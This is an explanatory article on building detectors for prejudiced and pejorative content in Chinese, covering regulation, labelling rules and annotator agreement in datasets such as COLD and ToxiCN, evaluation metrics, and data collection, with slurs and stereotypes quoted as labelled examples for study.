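# Detecting prejudiced and pejorative content with Chinese-language models

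## What a detector is asked to find and how it is scored

Prejudice detection is the automatic search for text that demeans people because of the group they belong to. A detector is any system that takes a text and outputs whether, or how, it is prejudiced or pejorative. Work on Chinese has dealt mostly with prejudice about sex, region, race and sexuality. People who run social platforms, prepare training text for language models, or operate chatbots need detectors.

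Platforms in China may soon have a legal duty to detect abusive content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on cyberbullying on 29 July 2026. The draft would require platforms to build classifiers for "cyberviolence", restrict abusive content and investigate the accounts behind it (Stan, *China drafts cyberbullying rules that reach AI-generated abuse*, 2026). "Cyberviolence" covers harassing, defamatory or false information that harms a person. An insult aimed at a whole province may fall outside this definition because it has no individual victim.

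The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, requires companies to filter all training data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks. It also requires at least 90 percent of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks. Nine of these concern discrimination, covering ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health and a residual "other" category. The list does not name sexual orientation.

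Filters for training data can be very crude. *ChineseWebText 2.0* (2024) describes a large collection of Chinese web pages whose first filter dropped texts in which sensitive characters made up more than half of any line. A toxicity model then checked the rest. A line with one slur in twenty characters would pass the first filter. But aggressive filters also remove good text and can weaken the resulting model, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), a study of open training data.

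Chatbot operators run detectors on what users type and what the model replies. Researchers do the same to compare models. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) introduced *COLD*, the first openly available Chinese dataset of offensive language. They fed its sentences to CPM-Generate, a Chinese language model, and their detector flagged 32 percent of the continuations as offensive. Human readers who checked the output for 100 prompts judged 31 percent of it offensive.

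### Prejudice, offence and hate speech

Prejudice is a hostile or belittling attitude toward people because of their group. A detector analyzes only text, so its target is prejudice that someone has put into words. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace*, where they define bias as derogatory comment and exclude private attitudes.

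A pejorative is a word or phrase that belittles its target, either always or only in some contexts. *Chinese Offensive Language Detection* (Xiao, Bouamor and Zaghouani, 2024) cites "married donkey", an online insult for married women that is pejorative in almost any context.

Toxic language is the umbrella term for offensive language and hate speech. Offensive language is the wider category and covers any insulting, rude or disrespectful expression, whether or not it targets a group. Hate speech attacks or demeans people as members of a group. Lu, Xu and colleagues apply this distinction in ToxiCN, a set of 12,011 comments from the forums Zhihu and Tieba, published in *Facilitating Fine-grained Detection of Chinese Toxic Language* (2023). In one of their examples, a fan swears because his team has lost. They label the comment offensive but not hateful because the swearword only vents surprise.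 They label a comment as hate speech if it attacks a specific group, incites others against a minority, expresses prejudice based on stereotypes or distorted facts, or mocks a group, even if the writer may mean no harm.

Deng and colleagues use "offensive", "toxic" and "hate" interchangeably, so a score on their data measures something broader than a hate-speech score on ToxiCN does.

Within hate speech, the most important distinction for detection is between explicit and implicit prejudice. Explicit prejudice is stated openly, usually with an insult or a direct attack. Readers must infer implicit prejudice from a stereotype, a metaphor, irony or pity. Lu and colleagues illustrate implicit prejudice with a post that tells someone to stay out of "the fairy's business". The word 小仙女, "little fairy", is literally a compliment, but people online also use it to sneer at women they consider rude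 and demanding. No word in the post is an insult by its dictionary meaning, so a reader who does not know this usage will see nothing wrong with it.

Another of their examples, "My friend said Henan people often steal manhole covers," repeats an old slur against a Chinese province. Lu and colleagues put it in a separate category, "reporting", which they define as a post that documents or condemns discrimination while its writer expresses no hatred. The example fits that definition badly because it condemns nothing and passes on the stereotype by attributing it to a friend. It could just as well be called implicit prejudice. It is also odd that reporting counts as hate speech. Deng and colleagues treat anti-bias speech, text that mentions prejudice in order to oppose it, as inoffensive. A Henan native's post complaining about the manhole joke could therefore be labelled toxic in one dataset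 and harmless in the other.

In 2023 tests, the classifiers that Lu and colleagues trained were about ten percentage points less accurate on implicit posts than on explicit ones. They had fewer training examples of reporting than of implicit prejudice, but they did somewhat better on reporting, probably because phrases such as "he said" mark it.

### Features of written Chinese

Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that searches for a string of characters can find it where no such word exists. The sentence 今日本店休息 means "our shop is closed today", but it contains 日本, "Japan", because the last character of 今日, "today", is next to the first character of 本店, "this shop". A single character can also appear in many words. Xiao and colleagues give the example of 干, which is obscene in some contexts but is also part of 干活, "to work".

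Many Chinese characters share a sound, because Mandarin has only roughly 400 syllables, or about 1,300 counting tones, for several thousand characters in common use. Most people on the mainland type a word in pinyin, the Latin spelling of Mandarin, and pick the characters from a list, so choosing a sound-alike instead of the proper character takes one keystroke. In one regional insult that Lu and colleagues record, 满 (mǎn, "Manchu") replaces 蛮 (mán, "barbarian"). Writers can also type only the pinyin initials, as in "txl" for tóngxìngliàn, "gay".

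Chinese characters often combine smaller parts that have their own meanings. The character 默, "silent", consists of 黑, "black", and 犬, "dog", and some users write it as a racist insult. A model that treats each character as a single symbol has no direct access to those parts. This makes respelled insults easy to produce and hard to list.

### Kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a lexicon filter, which flags any text that contains a word from a list of insulting words. Deng and colleagues tested a public list of 14,000 sensitive words as a filter of this kind. The Chinese standard's reference methods suggest a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 100 for each form of discrimination.

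An encoder classifier learns from examples instead. It starts from a small pretrained model such as BERT, which Google trained to fill in blanks in large amounts of text. In the process the model acquires a way to turn each character, in its context, into a list of numbers. To build their detector, Deng and colleagues put a special marker in front of each post, passed the whole sequence through the model's 12 layers, and took the list of numbers, E, at the marker's position as a summary of the post. One added layer turns that summary into a probability that the post is offensive:

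p = sigmoid(W·E + b)

Here W and b are numbers to be learned, and the sigmoid function squeezes any value into the range from 0 to 1. The learning step is fine-tuning, which means further training of a pretrained model on labelled examples of the task. For each post with label y (1 for offensive, 0 for not), the training program computes the loss

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

and adjusts all the model's weights slightly to reduce it. The loss is close to zero when p is close to the label and grows steeply when the model is confidently wrong.

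A large language model is far bigger, writes text, and can follow instructions, so one can describe the task to it and ask for a verdict without providing any labelled examples. This is called zero-shot use. Deng and colleagues tried an early form in 2022, when they gave BERT a post followed by a question asking whether it was malicious or offensive, and compared the model's scores for filling in the blank answer with "yes" or "no".

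Large models can also be fine-tuned, so size and training method are separate choices. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model built on Alibaba's Qwen3 that receives the safety policy, the risk categories and the conversation, then writes an assessment and a category. It works from written instructions, but it is not a zero-shot detector because its developers also trained it on labelled examples.

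### Precision, recall and agreement

Suppose 100 posts include 20 prejudiced ones, and a detector flags 25 posts, 15 of them correctly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Not prejudiced | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are prejudiced, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of prejudiced posts that the detector flags, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. On a platform, low precision means moderators silence innocent users, and low recall means abuse stays up.

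Accuracy, the share of all 100 verdicts that are right, is 0.85 here. That sounds better than it is, since a detector that never flags anything would score 0.80. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHILLGuard*, a Chinese safety filter for chatbots, prefer F1 for this reason. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

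The harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, and the detector that never flags anything gets zero.

For the harmless posts, precision is 70 of 75 and recall is 70 of 80, which gives an F1 of 0.90. Macro F1, the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, is 0.78. Some authors, including Lu and colleagues, report a weighted average in which each class counts in proportion to its size. On these 100 posts the weighted F1 is 0.86, which is higher because the harmless class is easier and makes up 80 of the posts. Weighted and macro figures are therefore not directly comparable.

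With these measures the detectors that Deng and colleagues compared in 2022 look like this. The first three columns concern offensive posts only.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon filter, 14,000 words | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Baidu Text Censor, a commercial service | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| BERT, zero-shot | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
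| BERT, fine-tuned on COLD | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The lexicon filter and Baidu's service tie on macro F1, but the word list flags too many posts, while Baidu's service misses nearly four in five offensive ones. The zero-shot row is of historical interest only, because BERT is tiny by current standards and was not trained to follow instructions. In 2026, the largest CHILLGuard model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3, reached an F1 of 0.90, against 0.77 for the strict setting of Qwen3Guard. Yu and colleagues built the test set themselves and labelled it largely by a vote among language models, and it covers all kinds of unsafe content. CHILLGuard's average score across nine test sets was 0.78.

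Implicit prejudice makes word lists less accurate, as counts published by Lu and colleagues show. Their initial lexicon of explicit profanity matched 3,474 ToxiCN posts, of which 3,166 were toxic, so precision was 0.91, but recall was only 0.49. During annotation they added rarer swearwords and implicit insults such as "fairy". Recall rose to 0.67, but precision fell to 0.79 because many of the new words also have innocent uses. The extended lexicon still missed a third of the toxic posts, even though its compilers had added words while reading those same posts. More than half of ToxiCN is toxic, so precision would be lower in an ordinary stream of posts, where prejudice is rarer.

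All these scores take the human labels as the truth, and people disagree. Kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. Take the table of 100 posts again, and let the rows be one annotator's verdicts and the columns another's. They agree on 85 posts. But one calls 20 percent prejudiced and the other 25 percent, so two people labelling at random at those rates would agree on 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 65 percent. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible:

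(0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With three or more annotators, researchers use a variant called Fleiss' kappa. It takes the share of annotator pairs who agree on each post (one in three if the vote is two to one), averages that share over all posts, and then corrects for chance in a similar way.

Deng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 for agreement between annotators on whether a text is offensive. Lu and colleagues report 0.62, the lowest of their four labelling steps, for the similar question of whether a post is toxic. They attribute the disagreement mainly to implicit hate speech that relies on devices such as humour. Their rules counted such speech as toxic, but some annotators thought it was too mild.

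## Deciding what counts as prejudice

A trained detector can only reproduce the judgments of the people who labelled its examples. Its builder therefore has to start by writing labelling rules, which must settle whether rudeness to one person counts, whether a stereotype without an insult counts, and how to label people's descriptions of prejudice they have suffered. These rules differ across four Chinese datasets published between 2021 and 2023. The datasets predate current language models, but builders still face the same choices.

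### Four sets of rules

Deng and colleagues wrote three questions for labelling posts in COLD. Annotators first decided whether a post contained any targeted offence, open or veiled, against a person or a group. For offensive posts, they then decided whether the target was a group, such as women or Black people. For the others, they decided whether the post expressed an anti-bias opinion. Their answers divided the 5,323 test posts into 1,819 attacks on groups, 288 attacks on individuals, 668 anti-bias posts and 2,548 other inoffensive posts.

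A detector meant to find prejudice, rather than rudeness in general, needs to distinguish attacks on groups from attacks on individuals. One example in the guidelines calls a man disgusting because he made a woman undress in public to get her phone back. COLD counts this as offensive, but it is not prejudice. The 32,157 posts for training and validation are labelled only as offensive or inoffensive, so a model trained on them learns both kinds of attack as one class. This probably does little harm, because 86 percent of the offensive test posts attack groups. The lack of an anti-bias label may matter more. Deng and colleagues' detector correctly classified 89 percent of the other inoffensive posts but only 38 percent of the anti-bias posts.

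In ToxiCN's hierarchy of labels, annotators decide whether a post is toxic and, if so, whether it is general offensive language or hate speech. For hate speech they also record the target (sexism, racism, regional bias or anti-LGBTQ prejudice) and the form of expression. About 15 percent of the hateful posts have more than one target. Of the 5,645 hateful posts, 2,737 are explicit, 1,995 are implicit and 913 are "reporting", the label for posts that document or condemn discrimination. ToxiCN is the only one of the four datasets that labels how openly a post expresses prejudice. With the other three, a builder cannot tell from the labels whether a change to the detector helped with implicit prejudice or only with open insults.

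The two datasets also treat swearing differently. In COLD, offensive posts must have a target, so Deng and colleagues count a post that swears in admiration of a Black man as inoffensive. In ToxiCN, a football fan's post swearing because his team lost counts as toxic. ToxiCN's general offensive class has only 816 posts, and someone building a prejudice detector can leave it out.

Chatbots raise a further problem, because a reply may be harmless or prejudiced depending on the question. Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Identifying Social Bias in Dialog Systems*, introduced CDial-Bias, a set of 28,343 question-and-reply pairs from the forum Zhihu. Annotators labelled each reply in four steps:

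1. They read the reply alone and decided whether they needed the question to judge it. They did for 39 percent of replies.
2. They decided whether the reply expresses bias, discusses bias as a phenomenon, or is irrelevant to it.
3. They wrote down the group concerned, in their own words.
4. They judged the attitude as anti-bias, neutral or biased.

The second and fourth steps separate the subject of a reply from its attitude. CDial-Bias has labels for discussing discrimination fairly and for discussing it in a way that belittles the victims. It also covers prejudice about occupations. In one example, a writer generalises about a profession without using a slur, complaining that some software engineers see themselves as high earners and cannot wait to distance themselves from ordinary people.

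Such detailed labels cost money, and the evidence that they improve a detector is weak. Zhou and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to predict the attitude, then trained another that also predicted the topic and the answers to the first two steps. F1 on biased replies rose from 0.57 to 0.60, but weighted F1 over all classes rose by only 0.8 points, less than the typical variation of about 1.4 points between training settings. The labels may still be worth having, because a builder can use them to see which replies the detector gets wrong.

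*SWSR* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) deals only with sexism. It contains 8,969 comments from the microblogging site Weibo, 34.5 percent of them labelled sexist. Jiang, Yang and colleagues divided the sexist comments into stereotypes about appearance, stereotypes about cultural background, microaggressions and sexual offences, and recorded whether each comment targets an individual or a wider group. Their rules include bias expressed sarcastically or tacitly. One example, which contains no insult, says that women should look after the children and encourage their husbands' work.

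Category names can mislead anyone who combines datasets. Lu and colleagues, who built ToxiCN, give microaggressions as an example of implicit hate speech. In SWSR, "microaggression" covers any hostile, derogatory or negative remark about a gender group or a person, and includes more than half of the sexist comments. Jiang and colleagues, who built SWSR, illustrate the category with a crude sexual insult about married women. Mapping SWSR's microaggressions to ToxiCN's implicit class would therefore put open abuse in that class.

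SWSR's rules also cover men inconsistently. The basic test refers to "gender groups", so an insult to men can be sexist. But the definition of cultural stereotype mentions only claims that men are superior to women, and the definition of sexual offence mentions only female victims. Hostile generalisations about men therefore have to go under the appearance or microaggression categories.

### One post under COLD and ToxiCN

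One example in COLD's guidelines is about the early 2000s, when many people from other provinces came to Guangdong, in southern China, to make a living. Its writer says that Guangdong people really did discriminate against them, but that relations later became much better.

An annotator following COLD's guidelines finds no targeted offence in the post and moves on to the question about anti-bias opinion. According to a note on that question, anti-bias speech may include neutral descriptions of existing bias, so the annotator labels the post anti-bias and therefore inoffensive.

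Under ToxiCN, the post fits the definition of reporting. That makes it hate speech and therefore toxic, with regional bias as its target.

An annotator could also use ToxiCN's own rules to reach the opposite answer. Annotators first decide whether a post is toxic, which Lu and colleagues describe as being rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The Guangdong post is none of these, and it does not obviously meet any of their criteria for hate speech either. An annotator who took these definitions literally would mark the post as non-toxic and never reach the reporting label. Annotators often did reach it, since 913 posts are in that class.

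The other two datasets are closer to COLD. Jiang and colleagues treat neutral descriptions and testimonies of sexism as non-sexist. In CDial-Bias, the Guangdong post would probably count as discussing bias, with a neutral attitude.

ToxiCN's choice is defensible, since a platform may want to find second-hand stereotypes such as the one about manhole covers. A separate class outside hate speech would let the platform find them without treating a victim's account as an attack.

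COLD's boundary is also unclear. In another of its examples, the poster claims that white people rarely discriminate against Asians, while Black people bully them and think them short and weak. This post also reports discrimination, but Deng and colleagues label it an attack on a group, seemingly because it makes a sweeping accusation against Black people, whereas the Guangdong post describes a past period and gives a reason. Still, the Guangdong post generalises about the people of a province, and a reader from Guangdong might well object.

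### Training on both datasets

Labelled Chinese data is scarce, so a builder may want to pool COLD and ToxiCN under a single toxic or non-toxic label. Similar reports of discrimination would then be labelled non-toxic in COLD and toxic in ToxiCN. If the model cannot tell these reports apart and a share q of them is labelled toxic, it minimises the fine-tuning loss by giving each one a probability q of being toxic. COLD's training posts have no anti-bias label, but about one in eight of its test posts is anti-bias. At that rate, the training set would contain about 4,000 anti-bias posts. Pooled with ToxiCN's 913 reports, they would make q about 0.18. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector would classify nearly all such posts as non-toxic because COLD is larger, without having learned to distinguish condemning a stereotype from passing it on.

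A model may also learn to tell the datasets apart. Deng and colleagues removed emojis from the posts in their dataset, while Lu and colleagues kept them. The model could learn that a post with an emoji is hateful and one without is not. It would then score well on both test sets but make senseless decisions on new posts.

Detection of regional prejudice would worsen most. In COLD's test set, 369 of the 668 anti-bias posts concern region. In ToxiCN, 602 of the 913 reports come from the region topic, and they make up more than half of that topic's toxic posts. Even a model trained on ToxiCN alone would learn to recognize regional hatred largely from posts that report it without expressing it.

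ToxiCN is fairly easy to correct. It includes the expression label for each hateful post, so a builder can pull out the 913 reports, reread them, and move the harmless ones to the non-toxic class. Posts that merely attribute a stereotype to a friend can keep their current label. Correcting COLD would take more work, because a builder would have to relabel the inoffensive posts in its training data to find the anti-bias ones.

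### Which groups to cover

Companies that offer generative AI in China have an official list of the kinds of discrimination to look for. It is in an appendix to the national standard described earlier, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025). The table gives the official wording and shows which of the four datasets cover each kind as a topic.

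| Official term | Discrimination by | Datasets that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 民族歧视 | Ethnicity | COLD, ToxiCN and CDial-Bias, under race |
| 信仰歧视 | Belief | None |
| 国别歧视 | Nationality | COLD and CDial-Bias, partly, under race |
| 地域歧视 | Region | COLD, ToxiCN, CDial-Bias |
| 性别歧视 | Gender | All four |
| 年龄歧视 | Age | None |
| 职业歧视 | Occupation | CDial-Bias |
| 健康歧视 | Health | None |
| 其他方面歧视 | Other aspects | ToxiCN, for sexual orientation |

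Individual posts may touch on belief, age or health, but nobody collected or labelled these datasets with those topics in mind. Lu and colleagues attribute one gap to Chinese platforms, which already filter out posts that attack disabled people and so leave researchers few examples. A detector for the whole official list would need new data.

The match is loose even where both sides cover a subject. The standard has no separate entry for race, 种族. Its term 民族 usually refers to ethnic groups such as the Hui or the Uyghurs, whereas much of COLD's race data concerns Black people. The standard names the kinds of discrimination without defining them, so an insult to Black people could come under ethnicity, nationality or "other". It also lists the promotion of ethnic hatred, 宣扬民族仇恨, in a different group of risks, next to terrorism and separatism, so a builder has to decide which texts count as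 discrimination and which as promoting ethnic hatred.

The standard distinguishes mentioning a group from demeaning it. Its reference tests include questions a chatbot should answer, with at least 20 each on ethnicity, gender, age, occupation and health, among other subjects. The State Administration for Market Regulation allows a chatbot to refuse at most 5 percent of a sample of such questions. A company that screened users' questions with a detector triggered by group names would probably fail this test.

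### Annotators and their agreement

Deng and colleagues hired 17 native speakers, nine men and eight women, including people from Henan and the northeast, whose people are often the targets of regional insults. Three of them labelled each test post, and the label was decided by majority vote. Lu and colleagues used nine annotators from five provinces, all with a background in linguistics, and had at least three label each post. CDial-Bias had 26 annotators aged 20 to 50. For SWSR, three doctoral students, two women and one man, labelled everything, so the labels reflect what a very small and highly educated group considers sexist.

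| Dataset | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| COLD, test posts only | Fleiss' kappa | 0.819 for offensive or not; 0.757 for the four classes |
| ToxiCN | Fleiss' kappa | 0.62 for toxic or not; 0.75 for offensive or hateful; 0.65 for target group; 0.68 for expression |
| CDial-Bias | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.46 for need of context; 0.54 for expressing or discussing; 0.75 for attitude |
| SWSR | Cohen's kappa | 0.82 for sexist or not; 0.77 for category; 0.86 for target type |

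The agreement scores don't show that COLD's annotators were more careful than ToxiCN's, partly because the measures differ. Krippendorff's alpha is related to kappa but can handle missing labels. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, so the SWSR figures are presumably averages over pairs. Jiang and colleagues also report 72 percent agreement for the sexist class and 96 percent for the non-sexist class. With only two classes, kappa is the same for both, so these figures must measure something other than kappa.

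COLD and ToxiCN use the same measure of agreement, but on different posts and questions. Deng and colleagues selected COLD's test posts from different ranges of their classifier's scores, which affects how many difficult cases the set contains. In ToxiCN, a disputed rule on mild hate speech lowered agreement.

The agreement values for ToxiCN's finer levels, from 0.65 to 0.75, leave out some of the annotators who disagreed. When an annotator in the minority had chosen the wrong top-level label, Lu and colleagues discarded that person's finer labels, brought in new annotators and recalculated the agreement. The values therefore do not show that target group or expression is easier to judge than toxicity.

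Kappa also depends on how common each class is. If two annotators agree on 90 percent of posts and each labels half of them toxic, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.80. If they still agree on 90 percent but each labels only a tenth toxic, chance agreement rises to 82 percent and kappa falls to 0.44.

Class balance does not explain the gap in kappa between COLD and ToxiCN. About 40 percent of COLD's test posts are offensive and 54 percent of ToxiCN's posts are toxic, so chance agreement is about 52 and 50 percent. The kappa scores therefore imply that pairs of annotators agreed on roughly 91 percent of posts in COLD and 81 percent in ToxiCN. The remaining difference comes from the posts, the labelling rules and the annotators, but the published figures do not show how much each contributes.

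COLD's two figures are easier to compare because the same people labelled the same posts. The same calculation for the four classes gives about 85 percent agreement. Distinguishing individuals from groups, and anti-bias speech from other harmless posts, therefore lowers agreement by around seven points, which seems acceptable for labels that COLD's training data lacks. The distinction between expressing and discussing bias looks harder. It would help classify ToxiCN's reports, but CDial-Bias's annotators reached an alpha of only 0.54 on it.

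China's standard requires less than any of these projects did. The labeler and reviewer must be different people, and at least one reviewer must approve each safety label. The State Administration for Market Regulation does not require independent labels from several people, so a company can comply without finding out how often its annotators would disagree.

When annotators disagree, the rule for choosing the final label affects implicit prejudice more than open insults. COLD and ToxiCN use the majority label. Zhou and colleagues marked a reply as biased if even one annotator thought so, to avoid missing anything that might offend a group. Suppose three annotators work independently and each recognises a subtle stereotype half the time. A majority vote then catches 50 percent of such posts, and the single-vote rule catches 87.5 percent. But if each annotator also wrongly flags 5 percent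 of harmless posts, the single-vote rule mislabels 14 percent of them, and a majority vote mislabels less than 1 percent. Both rules give the same label to an open slur that all three recognise.

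## Collecting and labelling Chinese training data

Prejudiced posts are hard to find because Chinese platforms delete many of them. Lu and colleagues tried to collect posts from Weibo for the ToxiCN dataset, but the site's filters had left too few about race and LGBTQ people, so they used the forums Zhihu and Tieba instead.

Labelling a random sample of posts would be slow. If 2 percent of the posts still online were prejudiced, annotators would have to read 50,000 to find 1,000 prejudiced ones. Dataset builders therefore search where they expect prejudice and use a program for part of the labelling. Both shortcuts tend to find open insults more reliably than implicit prejudice.

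### Searching for posts

Deng and colleagues collected COLD's posts by searching for keywords on race, region and gender, and by copying the comments under much-discussed topics on Zhihu. Their keyword list contains a few slurs and phrases such as "racial discrimination", but most entries are ordinary names for people and places, including "Jews", "female driver", "mum" and nearly every Chinese province. *Cultural Compass* (Zhou, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2023) is therefore not quite right to count COLD among the datasets whose builders filtered for offensive words.

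A search for group names can find implicitly prejudiced posts that a search for slurs would miss, but it still misses posts that hint at a group without naming it. Collecting whole comment threads can catch some of these, and about 10 percent of COLD's posts contain none of the keywords.

Lu and colleagues also searched by topic, using words such as "housewife", "Asian", "Shanghai" and "bisexual". This gave them 15,442 comments, and they kept 12,011 after removing duplicates, advertisements and fragments too short to mean anything.

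The choice of platform affects which kinds of toxic posts a dataset contains. On Zhihu, 57 percent of toxic posts are either implicit or "reporting", a class that includes victims' own accounts, compared with 33 percent on Tieba. Lu and colleagues suggest adapting detection methods to the platform. Most of the gap comes from reporting. Implicit prejudice alone makes up 33 percent of toxic posts on Zhihu and 29 percent on Tieba, so a dataset builder looking for it would gain little by switching forums.

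A platform's own moderation records can include deleted posts that outsiders never see. *ChineseHarm-Bench*, a professionally annotated test set of harmful content in six categories, consists entirely of real-world data, which Ren and colleagues say came from violation records. Such records probably contain little subtle prejudice, though, since a post enters them only after a filter, a user or a moderator has flagged it.

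### COLD's semi-automatic labelling

Deng and colleagues labelled COLD's training posts with the help of a classifier, in repeated rounds:

1. Annotators labelled 500 posts as offensive or inoffensive, and the team fine-tuned BERT on them.
2. The classifier scored a batch of unlabelled posts for how likely each was to be offensive.
3. The team ranked the posts by score and divided them into bins.
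4. Annotators checked about 10 percent of each bin. If at least 90 percent of the classifier's labels in the sample were right, the whole bin went into the training set. Otherwise, annotators relabelled the entire bin by hand.
5. The team retrained the classifier on the larger training set and began the next round.

After six rounds they had all 32,157 posts for training and validation. The hand-labelled test posts brought COLD to 37,480.

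In the first round, the classifier was right only 58 percent of the time and tended to label everything inoffensive. Most scores fell between 0.2 and 0.5, so the team gave annotators posts from that range. Its performance stabilised after the third round, and the team then took more of the high-scoring posts to work faster. Choosing posts this way favours those that resemble the offensive ones the classifier already detects.

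The 90 percent rule can also let implicit prejudice through. Suppose a low-scoring bin holds 1,000 posts, of which 920 are harmless and 80 express a stereotype that the classifier missed. A sample of 100 would contain about eight of those 80. The classifier's labels would be about 92 percent accurate in the sample, so the bin would pass, and the other 72 or so prejudiced posts would enter the training set as inoffensive. The next classifier would learn that such posts are harmless. In a high-scoring bin, the mislabelled posts are likely to be harmless ones that contain a swearword or quote an insult.

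Chance adds further errors, because with a sample of 100, a bin with only 85 percent of its labels correct would still pass about one time in ten.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the unchecked posts add noise. They expect a fully hand-labelled training set to produce a better detector, and they invite users to relabel the data. COLD's labels cannot show how much of the mislabelled material is implicit prejudice.

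### ToxiCN's first pass with a word list

For their first pass, Lu and colleagues used a word list that combined HateBase, an international database of hate speech, with the lexicon of sexist terms that Jiang and colleagues had compiled for SWSR. A program flagged every comment that contained a listed word. The team then added other swearwords from the flagged comments to the list and repeated the search several times.

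The list flagged about half of ToxiCN's toxic posts. The program provisionally marked all 8,537 unflagged posts as non-toxic, but annotators found that 39 percent were toxic.

This second step makes ToxiCN's labels more reliable than COLD's for implicit prejudice. Several people read each unflagged comment, so a stereotype that the program missed still had a good chance of being labelled correctly. The tradeoff is that ToxiCN is only a third as large as COLD.

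The word list still shaped the labels. Annotators put most of the flagged posts directly in the general offensive class or the explicit hate class. These classes contain 3,553 posts, and the program had found 3,166 toxic posts, so up to 89 percent of the posts in the two classes could contain a listed word. In ToxiCN, "explicit" therefore nearly means "contains a word from the list". A detector that learned little more than the list would do well on explicit posts and badly on implicit ones, which may explain part of the gap in detection performance between them.

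### Group names and the toxic label

If most training examples that mention a group are hostile, a detector may treat the group's name as a sign of toxicity. All the models that Lu and colleagues trained wrongly flagged a post saying "He has posted before that he is txl", meaning gay. Lu and colleagues attribute the error to the training data, in which posts with such words are often toxic. They list "txl" among their examples of insults, although the person who wrote this post used it neutrally.

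Counts that Deng and colleagues published for COLD give a rough measure of the problem.

| Keywords in the post | Posts | Share offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 1,187 | 59% |
| Gender only | 7,103 | 57% |
| Race only | 12,139 | 49% |
| Region only | 11,515 | 42% |
| None | 3,854 | 39% |

In COLD, 49 percent of posts with a keyword are offensive, only ten percentage points more than among posts without one. The difference is small because searching for group names also turned up many harmless posts about the same groups. A detector trained on COLD therefore cannot do well just by spotting names.

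Outside COLD, the same detector may flag far too many harmless posts. In everyday text, posts that mention "mum" or "Shanghai" are nearly always harmless, whereas around half of the posts with such words in COLD are offensive. Adding ordinary posts that name the same groups to the training data should help, and these are easy to collect because so few need a toxic label.

### Translated English data

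English has much more labelled data than Chinese, so one option is to translate English data. Deng and colleagues tried this in 2022 with comments from a public competition run by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. They selected 59,000 comments, about half of them toxic, from the competition's 1.8 million. They translated these with Baidu's translation service and fine-tuned the Chinese version of BERT on the translations. They also trained a detector on the translated comments and COLD together.

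| Training data | Test data | Accuracy | Precision, offensive | Recall, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated English | Translated English | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Translated English and COLD | Translated English | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Translated English | COLD | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Translated English and COLD | COLD | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| COLD | COLD | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

The detector trained on translated comments was right 91 percent of the time on other translated comments, but only 60 percent of the time on the Chinese posts in COLD. Labelling every COLD post inoffensive would also be right 60 percent of the time. The detector found 72 percent of the offensive posts, but it also flagged nearly half of the inoffensive ones.

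Adding the translated comments to COLD did not improve the detector's accuracy. It slightly raised precision and lowered recall. A builder who wants that trade-off can usually get it without translation, by raising the score at which the detector flags a post.

Deng and colleagues blame cultural differences and translation errors. Translation errors are unlikely to be the main cause, because the detector did well on the translated test set despite them. The two datasets also cover different topics. The Jigsaw identity labels Deng and colleagues describe cover sexuality, religion, race and disability, while 39 percent of COLD's test posts are about region. The drop from 91 to 69 percent on translated comments is harder to explain, since the combined training set still included all the translated examples. Perhaps similar posts have different labels in the two datasets.

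### Training on Korean or English posts

A multilingual model has already seen text in many languages, so a builder can fine-tune it on posts in one language and use it on another without translation. In *Cross-Cultural Transfer Learning for Chinese Offensive Language Detection*, Zhou, Cabello and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the multilingual encoder XLM-R on Chinese, Korean or English posts and tested it on COLD. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) ran a similar experiment across 14 languages, with a different Chinese dataset and newer models, including a small version of Google's Gemma 4.

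| Training data | XLM-R on COLD, F1 for offensive posts (2023) | Gemma 4 on other Chinese posts, macro F1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Korean | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| English | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Chinese and Korean | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Chinese and English | 0.79 | not tested |

The two columns use different measures and test posts, so results can be compared only within a column. In both, Chinese training data is clearly best, and Korean data is a better substitute than English.

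Zhou, Cabello and colleagues attribute the advantage of Korean over English to culture, but their English data also differed from COLD in topic and labelling. It consists of tweets about immigrants and women, labelled for hate speech, which is a narrower category than COLD's offensive language. The model trained on it missed more than half of the offensive Chinese posts and did worst on posts about region. The Korean dataset covers more topics and, like COLD, labels offensive language. It was also larger, but it still gave better results than the English data when the researchers cut it to 13,000 posts.

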